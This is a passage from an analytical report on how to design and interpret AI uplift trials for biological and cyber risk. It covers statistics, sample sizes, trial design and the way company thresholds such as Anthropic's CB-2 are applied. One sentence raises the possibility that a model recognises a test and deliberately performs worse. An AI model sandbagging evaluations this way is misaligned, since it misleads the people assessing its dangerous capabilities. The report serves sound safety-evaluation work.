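The critic would rather ask experts directly how much damage to expect, since experts can take such responses into account. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and are less likely to interpret them differently, and that a detailed model shows where the risk comes from. Both have a point, but if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, the critic is right that multiplying the steps into a single figure hides their disagreement. Asking experts for both the step estimates and the total, as Righetti did with the reviewers, at least shows that disagreement.

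The assumed number and type of actors affect Righetti's ratio more than any other change considered here. The 90% interval for the rate at which PhD biologists would try runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year. AI makes an epidemic 17 times as likely at the low end but only 2.7 times as likely at the high end, because most of the baseline risk there comes from people whom AI helps least. The absolute increase is larger at the high end, at 2.1 percentage points compared with 0.9.

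Kim and Potluri calculate their annual totals by multiplying the harm per attempt by 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017, as though every mass murderer had switched to following the AI's instructions. The totals are proportional to the number of attempts, which testing the AI system does not help to estimate.

A later study, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, focuses on one capability, which it identifies as the main bottleneck for a type of very damaging cyberattack. It examines a scenario in which AI gives this capability to a quarter of moderately skilled attackers. In a small pilot survey, this scenario roughly tripled the median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026, and raised median expected damages two- to fivefold. As in Righetti's model, the risk rises because more people can pass one hard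 step, and the total depends on how many of them would want to attack.

Where attacks are already common, a much smaller relative uplift can do as much harm. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* calculates that if cybercrime costs nearly $500 billion a year, a 20% increase would add about $100 billion, even if AI gave criminals no new kind of ability. Righetti's sevenfold increase in the chance of an epidemic comes to about the same amount when each life lost is assigned a standard monetary value. But cybercrime records are too incomplete for anyone to detect a 20% rise directly.

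## How to design an uplift study for a multi-step project

Most uplift trials measure success on separate tasks or the quality of a written plan. Researchers can get closer to measuring success on the whole project without letting anyone attempt anything dangerous. But they have to design the trial to account for retries, differences in skill, time freed by AI help, and changes of plan, each of which can distort the result.

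### Whose success, and which measure

Before a trial starts, the researchers should write down whose success they will measure, what counts as success, and which number they will base their conclusion on. Otherwise they can usually find a group or measure afterwards that supports what they expected.

Gupta and colleagues set minimum and maximum levels of training for their participants, who in most subjects needed at least one college course in the field but could not have finished a degree in it. The maximum matters because skilled people account for a large share of whole-project successes. If a few near-experts join a trial of novices, the result may depend mainly on which arm they are assigned to.

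They also decided in advance that a difference would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the measure's range, which is 10 percentage points for the chance of success. An AI system that raised the chance from 1% to 9% would not count, even though success would be nine times as likely. The rule makes sense if the worry is the harm from each attempt, but much less if it is that a rare disaster becomes nine times as frequent.

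When a trial reproduces only part of a project, relative uplift is usually the better measure to base decisions on. Suppose the trial leaves out one step, which one person in ten completes with or without AI. If success on that step is independent of success on the others, the trial's absolute uplift will be ten times too large, but its relative uplift will still be right. An analyst can then combine the relative uplift with a separate estimate of the baseline success rate.

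*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a finding that includes the population, task, kind of AI access, effect with its interval, comparison and study period. For the Active Site trial, the statement would read roughly like this: among people with very little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the chance of completing three core tasks within eight weeks by −1.4 percentage points, compared with internet access alone, with a relative uplift between 0.24 and 2.62. This wording makes clear that the finding does not cover experts, later models or a complete project.

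### What to record at each step

A single pass or fail at the end hides most of what a trial could reveal.

| Record for each step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Who began it | Counting people who never reached the step as having failed it |
| Every attempt and its result | Mistaking persistence for skill |
| Start and finish times | Missing a gain in speed that would matter under a tighter deadline |
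| Errors, and when (if ever) the participant noticed them | Crediting AI with better work when it really helped people find mistakes |
| AI use in both arms, with the model version | Comparing AI users with other AI users, or mixing several models together |

The last row is harder to carry out than it sounds. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools, including AI-written search summaries, on the control arm's devices and network. Four of the 76 control participants still reported using AI occasionally, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. If participants work close enough to share an AI system's answers, researchers can randomise whole groups instead of individuals.

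The AI arm also received new models as companies released them, including one on day 28 of 39. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed, which makes the results easier to attribute to one model. But real users switch to the newest model, so adding models during the study may better reflect the real risk.

### Attempts, deadlines and the stand-in project

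The number of attempts and the deadline should match the threat being studied. Unlimited attempts over eight weeks represent a patient person with plentiful supplies. Someone who can make only one attempt may get a much larger relative uplift from the same AI system.

It is safer to start with generous limits on time and attempts, because a study with tight limits can't show what would have happened under looser ones. If researchers log every attempt, they can later estimate the results under tighter limits by counting only first attempts, or only successes in the first four weeks. These estimates are rough, because people who know they have one attempt will prepare more carefully.

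Fixing the order of tasks gives better estimates of AI's effect on each step, while letting participants choose the order gives a better idea of what they would achieve on the whole project. In the Active Site trial, participants could often choose which task to work on, and the researchers released the tasks at different times. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't cleanly separate AI's effect on one task from the effects of timing and participants' choices.

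The project used in the study has to be a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, expertise, time and materials, calculating how similar any two tasks are, and testing whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Their standard for a valid stand-in is low. They ask in one place that it explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Nobody can run the final check of comparing the stand-in with the dangerous project.

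To learn how retries, freed time or early mistakes affect a long project, researchers could study any project with difficult, connected steps, such as building a scientific instrument from parts. Only the baseline and AI's gain on each step need to be measured on work that resembles the threat.

### Designs that separate the mechanisms

Starting some participants midway through the project can help measure AI's effect on a late step. Comparing only the people in each arm who reached that step can mislead, because AI may have changed who reached it. Suppose each arm has 50 strong and 50 weak participants. At step 1, strong participants always pass, while weak ones pass 20% of the time without AI and 80% with it. At step 2, strong participants pass 80% of the time and weak ones 20%, with or without AI.

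Without AI, 50 strong and 10 weak people reach step 2, and 70% of them pass it. With AI, 50 strong and 40 weak people reach it, and only 53% pass. The pass rate falls because AI helped more weak people get that far, which makes it look as if AI made people worse at step 2. If the researchers instead choose people at random to start at step 2, with step 1 already done for them, half pass in both arms.

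Starting people midway also produces more data about the late steps. If a fifth of 100 participants reach step 6, the researchers get data on that step from 20 people. Starting 50 of the 100 at step 6 would raise that to about 60, the 50 plus about 10 of the others.

Researchers can randomly assign people to have AI in the first half of a project, the second half, both or neither. Suppose 10% succeed with no AI, and 20% succeed with AI in either half alone. If the gains multiply, 40% should succeed with AI in both halves.

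A figure well below 40% would suggest that people with AI in one half had already used the time saved to do the other half better, which left AI less to improve there. A figure well above 40% would fit Trammell's argument about learning, which is that people who leaned on AI early may struggle to do the later steps by hand but not if AI helps with those steps too. But differences in skill could also push the figure above 40%, if the same people gain most from AI in both halves.

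Measuring such an interaction takes about four times as many people as measuring an effect equally precisely in an ordinary two-arm trial. With the same total number of people, each of the four groups is half as large as an arm of the ordinary trial, and the estimate depends on all four. Its standard error is therefore about twice as large.

If every team must follow a fixed plan, the study can't measure how much AI helps teams find a better route. To measure this, researchers could give half the teams in each arm a fixed plan and the other half only a goal, then record which route each team took and when it switched. This requires a stand-in project that people can complete in more than one way.

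**Testing the AI alone.** Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to test the AI alone, as well as people with and without it. They divide the score of people with AI by the score of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. For the set of problems mentioned earlier on which the best model outscored novices with AI, the ratio is 0.70. A ratio below one suggests that users are holding the AI back, so uplift could rise quickly if they learned to trust it more or if it could act without them.

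**Separating new plans from revised ones.** Gupta and colleagues divided their 527 participants into three groups. One wrote a plan with AI, one wrote a plan without it, and one wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. This design measures AI's help with writing a new plan separately from its help with improving an existing one. However, nobody revised a plan without AI, so the improvement between the two days includes whatever people would have gained from a second day with a search engine. A fourth group that revised without AI would have shown the size of that gain.

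### Linking each person's results

To estimate whole-project success from results on separate steps, researchers need to know which results belong to the same person. A common kind of model gives every person a skill and every step a difficulty. If p is the chance that a person passes a step, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = person's skill − step's difficulty + AI's gain on that step (for people with AI)

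whole-project success = the average, over all people, of p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ

Because the model multiplies each person's probabilities before averaging across people, it avoids the error of multiplying average success rates.

Suppose a project has three equally hard steps, and a typical person passes each half the time. Skill is normally distributed, so that someone one standard deviation above average passes a step 82% of the time and someone one standard deviation below passes 18% of the time. AI doubles everyone's odds of passing each step.

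| | Average success on a step | Averages multiplied | Linked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 12.5% | 23.5% |
| With AI | 62% | 23.9% | 35.6% |
| Relative uplift | 1.24 | 1.91 | 1.52 |

Multiplying the averages badly understates how many people finish and overstates the relative uplift.

The linked model can also use incomplete records, such as those from people who started midway or ran out of time. To allow for retries, researchers can simulate many people with different skills, let each repeat failed steps under the threat scenario's rules, and count how many finish.

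The model shown here assumes that skill at one step carries over fully to the others, which is doubtful when one step is reading and the next is delicate manual work. Researchers can test this assumption by comparing the number of people the model predicts will finish with the number who do. Hong and colleagues used a similar model but chose it after seeing the data. Researchers running a new trial should specify their model in advance and shouldn't expect it to make up for a small sample.

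### How many people a trial needs

If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately:

n = 7.85 × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / (p₁ − p₀)²

The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 430. The table shows how quickly n grows as success becomes rarer (the smallest figures are rough).

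| Success without AI | To detect a doubling | To detect a tripling | To detect a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 | 770 | 280 |
| 5% | 430 | 140 | 50 |
| 10% | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | – |

With 77 people in each arm, the same test would detect a rise from 5% to 10% only about 22% of the time. (Hong and colleagues' figure of 36% for a doubling of the odds is higher mainly because they tested for a difference in only one direction.) A null result from a trial that size therefore can't exclude a doubling. Even if four people had succeeded in each arm, the 95% interval for the relative uplift would have run from about 0.26 to 3.9.

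Showing that AI does not double the success rate takes a larger trial than detecting a doubling. If the true success rate is 5% in both arms, a trial needs about 620 people per arm for an 80% chance that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ends below 2. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They want researchers to set a limit on the effect in advance and show that the effect falls within it.

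Researchers disagree about whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims to limit false positives in a young field, which raises the number of people per arm from 430 to about 730. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse, so they recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, which takes about 710 people. They also recommend lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes, and warn that the strict Bonferroni correction, which Gupta and colleagues used, can hide real risks.

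The strict standard suits a scientific claim that others will build on, and the lenient one suits a decision about safeguards that a company can later relax. A trial that publishes its estimates and intervals can serve both purposes. The choice of the smallest effect of concern matters more than either standard. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold rise as an example. At a 5% baseline, a trial needs only about 76 people per arm to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise that large, which is almost exactly the size of the Active Site trial. But a company that planned its trials around a fivefold rise would miss most doublings.

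The baseline success rate is the easiest number to get wrong. Hong and colleagues expected about 75 people per arm to be enough, but they had overestimated how many would finish. A larger pilot would help, as would a rule that lets researchers keep recruiting until enough people have succeeded in both arms combined, as long as they don't look at which arm the successes come from.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* prioritizes describing what participants do over testing a yes-or-no hypothesis. That is the only sensible approach for a pilot with ten people, and careful observation can show why people failed, which success rates can't. A company deciding on safeguards still needs an estimate of how large the uplift is, so large trials should both observe participants closely and estimate the uplift.

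### Cost, timing and realism

Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's two senior researchers, described the lessons of running it in the METR post mentioned earlier. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 430 people in each arm would cost about $10.7 million, but the true figure should be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

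Righetti found staff scarcer than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and Righetti stresses the need for people who can run operations well.

Timing is a more basic problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Righetti suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies apply to every model. This works only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

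Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps by predicting uplift from benchmark scores. There isn't enough data for that yet, since their survey of public studies lists only nine uplift ratios, from several different tasks. A formula fitted to past gains could also miss a sudden jump in uplift when AI removes the last bottleneck.

Even a large trial may overstate or understate real-world uplift. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) lists reasons for both errors. A trial may overstate uplift if the stand-in is too simple, or if it supplies infrastructure that a malicious person would struggle to obtain. It may understate uplift because real attempts can last much longer, and the people behind them may be more determined than paid volunteers.

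Besides participants' slow learning, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that a model recognises a test and performs worse than it could. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so it isn't safe to assume they cancel out.

Collecting forecasts before the results come out adds little to a study's cost, and it makes it harder for people to convince themselves afterwards that they expected the result all along. Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

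### Anthropic's two thresholds

A trial affects safety only if somebody acts on the result. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic technical backgrounds, and CB-2 covers new weapons.

Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the version in force in April 2026 applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded that many models already met this description if it was read literally, but said that a literal reading didn't match the risks it had in mind.

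By September, a model had to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to new weapons. A well-resourced team using the model had to be able to complete the entire process, from design to use, without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

In June, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, which is close to the April wording of the threshold.

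In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2 either. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only people with considerable expertise would catch. Much of the evidence came from small expert panels. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero. Anthropic still applied the expanded safeguards it had chosen for Mythos 5. As a precaution, it also treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to be sure.

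With an end-to-end threshold like CB-2, it is much easier to defend the claim that a model has not crossed it than the claim that it has. Showing that a model has crossed it requires evidence that the whole chain of steps would work, which nobody can ethically test, while a single step where the model is still weak is enough to show that it hasn't. A company can therefore conclude in good faith, for a long time, that its model is below the threshold while AI removes one barrier after another.

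Under the failure argument, though, one remaining barrier doesn't show that AI has left the chance of success unchanged.

Anthropic did add safeguards before it thought the model had crossed the threshold. But it did so at its own discretion, and a company under more commercial pressure could choose not to without breaking any rule.

### Warning levels tied to bottlenecks

Some critics propose keeping end-to-end thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck. A company would commit in advance to stronger safeguards if, for example, a trial showed that AI doubled the success rate on a step that most unassisted people fail, or halved the amount of expert correction a plan needed. Once AI reached a warning level, the company would have to justify not acting.

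The main objection to step-level triggers is that they would raise false alarms. A model may score very well on a step that people already pass without AI. If 95% pass unaided, perfect help raises the project's chance of success by a factor of only 1.05. False alarms can also arise by chance. If a company tests ten steps separately at the 5% significance level and AI helps with none of them, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

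*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a minimum threshold for all companies that is meant to avoid this. Experts would estimate the gain from AI at each stage, with ranges, and a simulation would combine the gains into a relative uplift for the whole chain. The threshold would trigger if the 90th percentile of the simulated ratios exceeded a limit such as 2, and only if the gains came mainly from the stages where people usually fail. The proposal excludes stages on which AI systems already score near the maximum, on the grounds that further gains there would not change the overall chance of success.

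Combining the steps before applying the limit is an improvement, but excluding stages where the AI gets a top score goes too far, because that score doesn't show that people could complete those stages without AI. If AI raises the share of people who pass an early stage from 40% to 80%, the whole project becomes twice as likely to succeed, even if every later stage stays just as hard. It would be better to exclude a stage only when most unassisted people already pass it, which a control arm can measure.

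The proposal cannot yet be used for biological risks because nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates it needs. For cyberattacks, the paper proposes a simpler approach, because AI agents can safely attempt a complete simulated attack. Its suggested minimum is one full completion of a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, within a fixed computing budget.

Two models released in April 2026 show why a shared minimum could matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the exercise in two of ten runs, and OpenAI classified it as a high cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

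A rule that a single completion can trigger needs a fixed number of runs as well as a fixed budget. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten runs and a 63% chance in a hundred. These runs measure only what AI can do alone, so a model could fail to trigger the rule and still greatly help a human attacker.
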